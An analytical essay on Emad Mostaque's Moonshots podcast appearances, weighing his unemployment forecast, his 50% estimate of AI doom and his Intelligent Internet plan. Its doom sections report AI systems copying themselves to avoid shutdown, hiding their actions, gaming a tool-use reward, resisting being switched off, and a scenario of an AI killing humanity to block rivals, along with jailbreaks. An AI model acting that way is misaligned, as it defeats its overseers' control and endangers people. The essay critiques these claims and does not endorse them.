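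The score could rise sixteenfold while unemployment fell partly because of timing. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so that month's job figures can hardly reflect it, and two slightly older models scored about 21% in the same table. The model also fails at most of the projects, so a client still needs someone to spot the failures and fix them. And a job includes much that a freelance brief leaves out, like working out what the customer wants and taking the blame when the work goes wrong.

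Companies are also slow to replace workers with AI. François cited a New York Fed survey from September 2025 in which 40% of service firms used AI but very few had laid anyone off because of it. Mostaque agreed that AI had cost very few jobs so far and expected the losses to start in 2026. Cheaper work can also increase demand, since a business that couldn't afford custom software at $50,000 may buy it at $5,000. And a firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave doesn't directly add anyone to the unemployment figures.

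He still has until April 2028, and improvements in AI capability favor his prediction. But his unemployment number looks too high unless there is a recession, which could easily add two points to unemployment by itself. In that case he would win without showing that AI was the cause.

### What the panel makes of it

The panel mostly accepts that the disruption is coming. In EP 184, Blundin took Mostaque's argument further and predicted that AI companies would offer five times the market rate for electricity, forcing state governors to choose between powering medical research and powering people's dishwashers. At the Abundance Summit in March 2026, recorded as EP 238, Diamandis reminded Mostaque of his forecast about programmers. "They've gone away in three years," he said, and called it "a correct prediction". It wasn't correct, at least not yet. AI had taken over much of the writing of code,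 but Mostaque's own company still employed engineers, and Diamandis had just invited "coders, if they still exist" to his September event.

Ismail is the most confident that the economy will absorb the job losses. In Moonshots' *AI Experts Debate AI Job Loss, The End of Privacy* (2025), an episode without Mostaque, he compared AI to cash machines, which let banks open more branches because each needed fewer tellers. He also described an Uber driver who had moved into renting out cars and managing Airbnbs. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, predicted 20–40% unemployment in some sectors within two to three years and told the panel that their optimism came from privilege. In EP 238, Ismail pointed out that IBM was hiring many entry-level staff because they were better with AI than older workers. This is a good counterexample to Mostaque's claim that graduates' jobs go first, though it involves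 only one company.

Diamandis is more interested in purpose than in wages. When a physics student asked him why anyone would want to live longer if robots did the thinking, he answered that most people work to survive and never dreamed of the jobs they have. He wants to separate working to survive from the work people love, according to Moonshots' *Our Lives after the AI Revolution* (2025). His answer is a good one only if people can cover their living costs without those jobs.

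Nobody in EP 238 challenged Mostaque's timing directly, but two of the hosts said things that contradict it. Ismail recalled Blundin's view that if AI progress stopped that day, it would take 10 to 20 years to extract the value of existing models. Blundin replied "Yeah," though less than half an hour earlier he had called job losses "imminent". If that estimate is right, many employers will still be working out how to use today's models long after May 2028. The same doubt came up in episodes without Mostaque. In *RSI, Crypto as AI Money, & Classified Physics* (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026), the panel and the investor Ben Horowitz discussed whether the gap between what AI can do and what society adopts is wider than people think. The episode list in Moonshots' *Frontier Labs Want to Slow Down, OpenAI Delays Its 2026 IPO* (2026) also includes a late August discussion of why only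 4% of companies were cutting jobs because of AI.

In EP 238, an audience member who had helped fund a basic income project for homeless people in Denver pledged 1% of his wealth a year to a similar fund and asked others to join him. Diamandis agreed with the aim, but said he is willing to invest $100 to $1,000 for every dollar he donates. Ismail hoped a proposed prize would cut the cost of housing, food and energy to $250 a month, but thought it would take six or seven years to win, well after Mostaque's deadline. Mostaque then said that money had to come from being human and that nothing else would work.

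## Why does he put the chance of doom at 50%, and how does the show respond?

Mostaque's claims about wages assume that humanity survives, which he gives a 50% chance. He posted that figure on X on December 4, 2024, and has repeated it in interviews since. No known episode of *Moonshots* includes it, though he may have mentioned it during one of the long 2026 panels. He has explained the number on other podcasts.

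### From a pause letter to a coin toss

In March 2023 Mostaque signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Three years later, Mostaque told Shapira that he had signed partly because he was worn out ("I needed a break") and partly because nobody was discussing the technology. He recalled that he and Musk were the only heads of AI companies to sign, but Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, also signed. The pause would have done Stability AI little harm, because it had no language model close to GPT-4, and would have given it time to catch up.

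EP 36 came out on April 6, with a title that called halting AI training "hyper-critical for our security". Moonshots' *Stability AI Founder* (2023) lists about 24 minutes on whether to slow down, followed by a discussion of how to stop people abusing AI. In May, Mostaque said the worst case was that AI "basically controls humanity", and Mollman's *A.I. 'controls humanity' in the worst-case scenario* (2023) quoted him as hoping that it would find people "a bit boring". He also signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

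By November, his emphasis had changed. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Mostaque joined Diamandis on X Spaces to discuss who should govern AI. According to the listener's notes in Moonshots' *Who Will Govern the Future of AGI?*, he said that talk of extinction had "hijacked" the safety debate and was pushing governments to centralize authority over AI. He wanted standards for training data, like those for food ingredients, because a model that has never read about anthrax can't explain how to make it. The misaligned AI he worried about was a persuasive one that serves people ads.

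Better training data would make some kinds of misuse harder, but a model with web access can look up what its developers left out. Mostaque also said that containing AI was impossible because China and Russia already had GPT-4's weights, which someone had carried out on a USB drive. He gave no evidence for this. By 2026 he put it more carefully and told Shapira that lab security was so poor that "we must assume" rival governments had the best models.

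In March 2024, he warned Diamandis in EP 93 that centralized labs could "potentially kill us all". He said in Moonshots' *Why I’m Leaving My Company Immediately (Stability AI)* (2024) that the world had one to two years before centralized AI became the entrenched default. Two years later, his alternative still had no state champions.

His positions in November and March fit together fairly well, though they sound like a reversal in four months. In November he objected to people using extinction as a reason to concentrate power, and by March he was saying that concentrated power could lead to extinction. He told Shapira in spring 2026 that he had arrived at 50% "a couple of years ago" and that this was why he decided to leave. That fits his warning in EP 93, although there he mainly explained his exit by saying he was better at research and strategy than at running a company.

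### What the number means

When Shapira asked him to explain the figure, Mostaque said that the outcomes were "just very binary". He thinks AI will either go very badly wrong as it takes over critical work or solve most of the world's problems, with little in between.

That explains why he expects an extreme result, but not why he puts the odds at 50%. A passenger jet either lands safely or crashes, but the chance of a crash is far below 50%. To justify 50%, he would have to say how likely each step toward disaster is.

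In the scenario Mostaque considers most likely, a company builds a capable AI for some ordinary purpose. To keep existing, the AI copies itself to other machines. It then decides that the only way to stop people from creating a rival AI is to get rid of all the people. Mostaque answered "Yep" when Shapira asked whether this meant that everybody dies.

For AI to kill everyone, someone has to build one that could, it has to have that goal, it has to escape its developers' control, and nobody can manage to stop it. Mostaque considers the first step certain. For the overall chance to reach 50%, each of the other three would need to be about 79% likely, given the steps before it. At 70% each, the overall chance is 34%. He also thinks there are many other ways for AI to end badly, and each one adds to the risk. So 50% is a guess, though not an absurd one, and small changes in the assumptions behind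 it would change it a lot.

Mostaque also didn't say what period the 50% covers. He said that AI's takeoff, the point when its abilities start to grow very fast, would come between "around about now" and the next few years, and that superintelligence was probably five to ten years away. A 50% chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years is a risk of about 6.7% a year. Over a century, it is about 0.7% a year, which is still terrible but leaves much more time to act.

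The meaning of doom also varies. /brainpower's *The Founder of Intelligent Internet (ii.inc) has a 50% P(Doom)* (2026), a podcast episode from May, defines his 50% in its description as the probability that AI "ends civilization", which could happen with millions of people still alive. That is the podcast's wording, but his own answers vary too. He told Shapira that even if humanity survives, "the economy is screwed", along with people's jobs and sense of meaning. In July he appeared on The Beyond Tomorrow Podcast's *EMAD MOSTAQUE* (2026), with the headline claim that AI would end democracy. A world with no jobs and no democracy is neither extinction nor utopia, so he evidently does believe in something in between.

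He raised a third possibility on The Cognitive Revolution in late 2024, saying that humanity would also be in "a very bad scenario" without AI to help it. On that view, stopping AI isn't safe either, so his views on a pause are more complicated than a 50% chance of extinction would suggest.

### His evidence

Mostaque's main evidence is that AI models become more evasive as they become more capable. He pointed Shapira to the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, which describe models hiding what they are doing or trying to back themselves up. He also mentioned a GPT model that had learned to open a calculator and add one and one when it didn't need to, because its training had rewarded it for using the tool. Shapira, playing devil's advocate, said that the model was still useful and that its developers could fix such quirks. Mostaque answered that the faults are getting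 more serious, and that people may not get the chance to fix a model that can copy itself.

He puts nearly as much weight on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Mostaque said that a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator breaks each new model within hours, and that he might lower his own p(doom) if Pliny ever failed to break one. He compared the models to graduates with multiple personality disorder who have been trained to behave in public.

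Jailbreaks are good evidence that companies don't fully control their models. But a jailbreak needs a person who asks for something harmful, and in Mostaque's scenario the AI acts for itself. Whether a model can be jailbroken doesn't show whether it has dangerous goals. The evasive behaviour is closer to what he fears, although a model that tries to avoid shutdown in a test is still far from being able to kill eight billion people.

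His other examples are less reliable. He said an Alibaba model had diverted computing power during training to mine cryptocurrency, then added that he didn't know whether it was true. He also said Germany had shut its nuclear plants because of the Stuxnet worm, but the government ordered the final phase-out after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

The motive he gives his AI is also questionable. Most people couldn't build a rival superintelligence, so an AI that wanted to prevent rivals could seize the chip factories and data centres and leave everybody else alone. It would also need people to run the power stations until robots could. Mostaque could reply that robots will soon be able to, and that killing everyone is simpler than watching everyone. Shapira, who also puts his p(doom) at 50%, called the AI's reasoning "totally rational" and didn't press Mostaque on it.

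### Would his plan help?

Shapira asked what the risk would be if everybody supported the Intelligent Internet plan. Mostaque said he found it hard to see the risk going below 30 or 40%. Near the end of the conversation, he said it would be difficult to get below even 30%.

Cutting the risk by 10 to 20 percentage points would be an enormous achievement, since each point represents an average of 80 million lives in a world of eight billion people. But that figure depends on everyone adopting the plan, and if the chance of that is one in ten, the expected cut is only one or two points. Mostaque says that most people in AI put the risk at 10 to 20%, which he calls "Russian roulette odds". By his own estimate, the risk would still be 30 to 40% if his plan succeeded completely, about twice the odds in Russian roulette.

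He also hopes the state champions could use their buying power to influence how companies like OpenAI and Anthropic behave, since the champions would be among their biggest customers. "Maybe they will, maybe they won't," he said.

The more ambitious idea is that the network could resist a rogue AI the way Bitcoin resists fraud. Bitcoin's computers compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record, and they accept the version with the most computing work behind it. To rewrite the record, a cheat has to redo that work and overtake everyone else. A cheat who is six blocks behind and has 30% of the computing power has about a 0.6% chance of ever catching up, but one with more than half is certain to catch up eventually. Mostaque thinks a rogue AI would similarly "have to overcome the compute" of a large network of varied, well-defined agents before it could do lasting damage.

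Shapira asked why the AI would bother. If it is far more capable than people, as Mostaque had already agreed, it could "just know how to take over the world". Shapira is right. Computing power protects Bitcoin's record because rewriting the record requires computing, but it doesn't stop a thief from tricking someone into handing over their password, and it wouldn't stop an AI from releasing a virus.

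Mostaque's other beliefs make the analogy even weaker. Earlier in the conversation, he said that the world already has enough computing power to build superintelligence, and that finding the right idea takes very little energy. If so, a rogue AI could beat a much larger network by being cleverer. He also said that the public sector has less than 1% of the world's AI chips, so his network would start much smaller than the companies it is supposed to balance.

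He didn't really defend the analogy. He said the question was whether a mixture of humans and AIs would be more robust than a single AI that copies itself, and that there was "not much you can do" about the single AI now. He also conceded that his own system could go rogue, though he thinks openness makes this less likely. There is still a reasonable case for building defences that doesn't depend on Bitcoin. The network might help against a weaker AI that needs time to gather money and machines, because defenders with good AI would have a better chance of noticing it.

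### Is it too late to slow down?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about superintelligence for decades, proposes an international treaty that would give governments an off switch for AI development. Mostaque told Shapira that the treaty would be valuable but was "probably too late". He said politicians think of AI as something that does their taxes until it becomes dangerous, and then they see a weapon and want to have it first. A nuclear bomb also needs a long supply chain that inspectors can watch, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone can copy.

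The copying problem is serious, but he holds the treaty to a higher standard than his own plan. He rejects the treaty because governments won't agree to it, then estimates the benefit of Intelligent Internet by assuming that everyone adopts it. He does have one good reason to treat them differently. A few countries could get some benefit from setting up state champions even if the rest didn't, while one country that kept going could make a pause fail. But if the alternative is a 30% chance that everyone dies, a treaty with poor prospects is still worth attempting.

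The subject came up repeatedly on *Moonshots* in late summer 2026. EP 282, recorded on August 20, covered OpenAI's decision to pause some of its most advanced training. The AI education company SmarterX reported that the pause included OpenAI's largest planned run. It also reported that the pause followed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's own rules. A security incident involving Hugging Face also prompted the pause. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

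In spring, Mostaque had said of a pause that "no one's gonna do it". OpenAI's decision is a partial counterexample, since one leading company stopped some of its work without a treaty. The panel recorded EP 286 on September 4, with Astra back in the headline for its score on a reasoning test. The episode also covered the growing debate over banning superintelligence. EP 287 covered OpenAI agents that had hijacked a German website, and EP 288 directly addressed whether to slow AI down, prompted by warnings from the labs and a researcher's claim that the labs were "gambling with our lives".

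Mostaque was on all four episodes, but the Moonshots descriptions list topics rather than positions, so it is unclear who argued for or against slowing down. That summer, on another show, Into the Impossible, he chose a permanent worldwide pause over releasing every frontier model, though he doubted that a pause could work.

Earlier guests had mostly talked about whether slowing down was possible. On the 2024 summit panel, Gawdat said that fear and greed made it impossible (Moonshots, *AI Panel Discussion*, 2024). The February 2026 episode with Horowitz and colleagues also covered whether AI can or should be paused, and in it Horowitz recalled telling a Biden administration official that regulating AI meant regulating maths. That is a poor argument, because governments regulate many things made of maths, including bank risk models and encryption exports. Gawdat's argument is better, but even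 if people are too greedy to stop, they can still be wrong not to. The title of EP 288 at least includes the question of whether they should stop. The regulars returned to that question without Mostaque in EP 291, recorded six days later, discussing the labs' own push to slow the race and five possible bioweapon cases that Anthropic had flagged.

### How the show handles the risk

*Moonshots* usually mentions the risk of disaster and then moves on to the benefits. In posts from 2024, Diamandis quoted warnings about AI and then ended on an optimistic note. That March he interviewed Musk, who put the risk of catastrophe at 10–20% but called abundance the probable outcome, according to Moonshots' *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)*. Musk proposed training AI to be as truthful as possible and never forcing it to lie.

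Diamandis and Ismail discussed Musk's estimate in EP 94, a recap of the summit. The listener's notes in Moonshots' *Leading Experts Predictions on the Future of AI & AGI* record the other side of that estimate, an 80–90% chance of abundance. Like Mostaque, Musk expects the future to be either very good or very bad, but he thinks the good outcome is more likely than Mostaque does. Ismail argued that beings do less harm the more conscious they are, and that an AI a billion times smarter than people would treat them as people treat their pets. He thought Hollywood's stories of AI fighting humans over scarce resources made no sense in an abundant universe.

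People are kind to their pets, but they also keep billions of animals in factory farms, so intelligence and consciousness don't guarantee kindness. Ismail's point about scarcity is a decent answer to some doom scenarios, but not to Mostaque's, in which the AI kills people because they might build a competitor, not to take anything they have. It would have that motive however abundant the universe was.

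Mostaque also objects to Musk's plan for an AI that seeks the truth above all else. He told Shapira that he was "a bit terrified" by the idea, because such an AI might experiment on people to find things out. It would also have a good reason to stop anyone from turning it off, since it can't learn anything once it is off. These are real problems if an AI takes the instruction literally. Musk's supporters could say that he mainly wants a model that doesn't lie, which is a much more modest and sensible goal.

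Diamandis's optimism depends on AI becoming wise as well as clever. In The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast's *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating*, he argued that AI would bring unprecedented wisdom because it could simulate countless outcomes. But an AI can predict outcomes perfectly and still pursue one that is terrible for people. On the 2024 summit panel, Tristan Harris made the more practical objection that AI's benefits and risks come from the same abilities. An AI that can tutor a student in biology can also help someone make a bioweapon.

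Some listeners have noticed that the show's guests meet little resistance. One, writing up the November 2023 Moonshots conversation, pointed out that nobody spoke for the companies with closed models, and that Mostaque's claim that containment was impossible suited his business. The notes on EP 94 describe Ismail's theory about consciousness as interesting but unfalsifiable.

Shapira was much warmer. He praised Mostaque for stating his number openly when other AI leaders, such as Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, keep theirs to themselves. The praise is fair, because Mostaque has committed himself to a figure of 50% that others can question, and that can't be good for selling AI to governments. But Shapira agreed with him about nearly everything. He said it was nice to meet "a fellow sane person", and Mostaque replied, "Confirmation bias, yeah." So Shapira questioned the number only gently.
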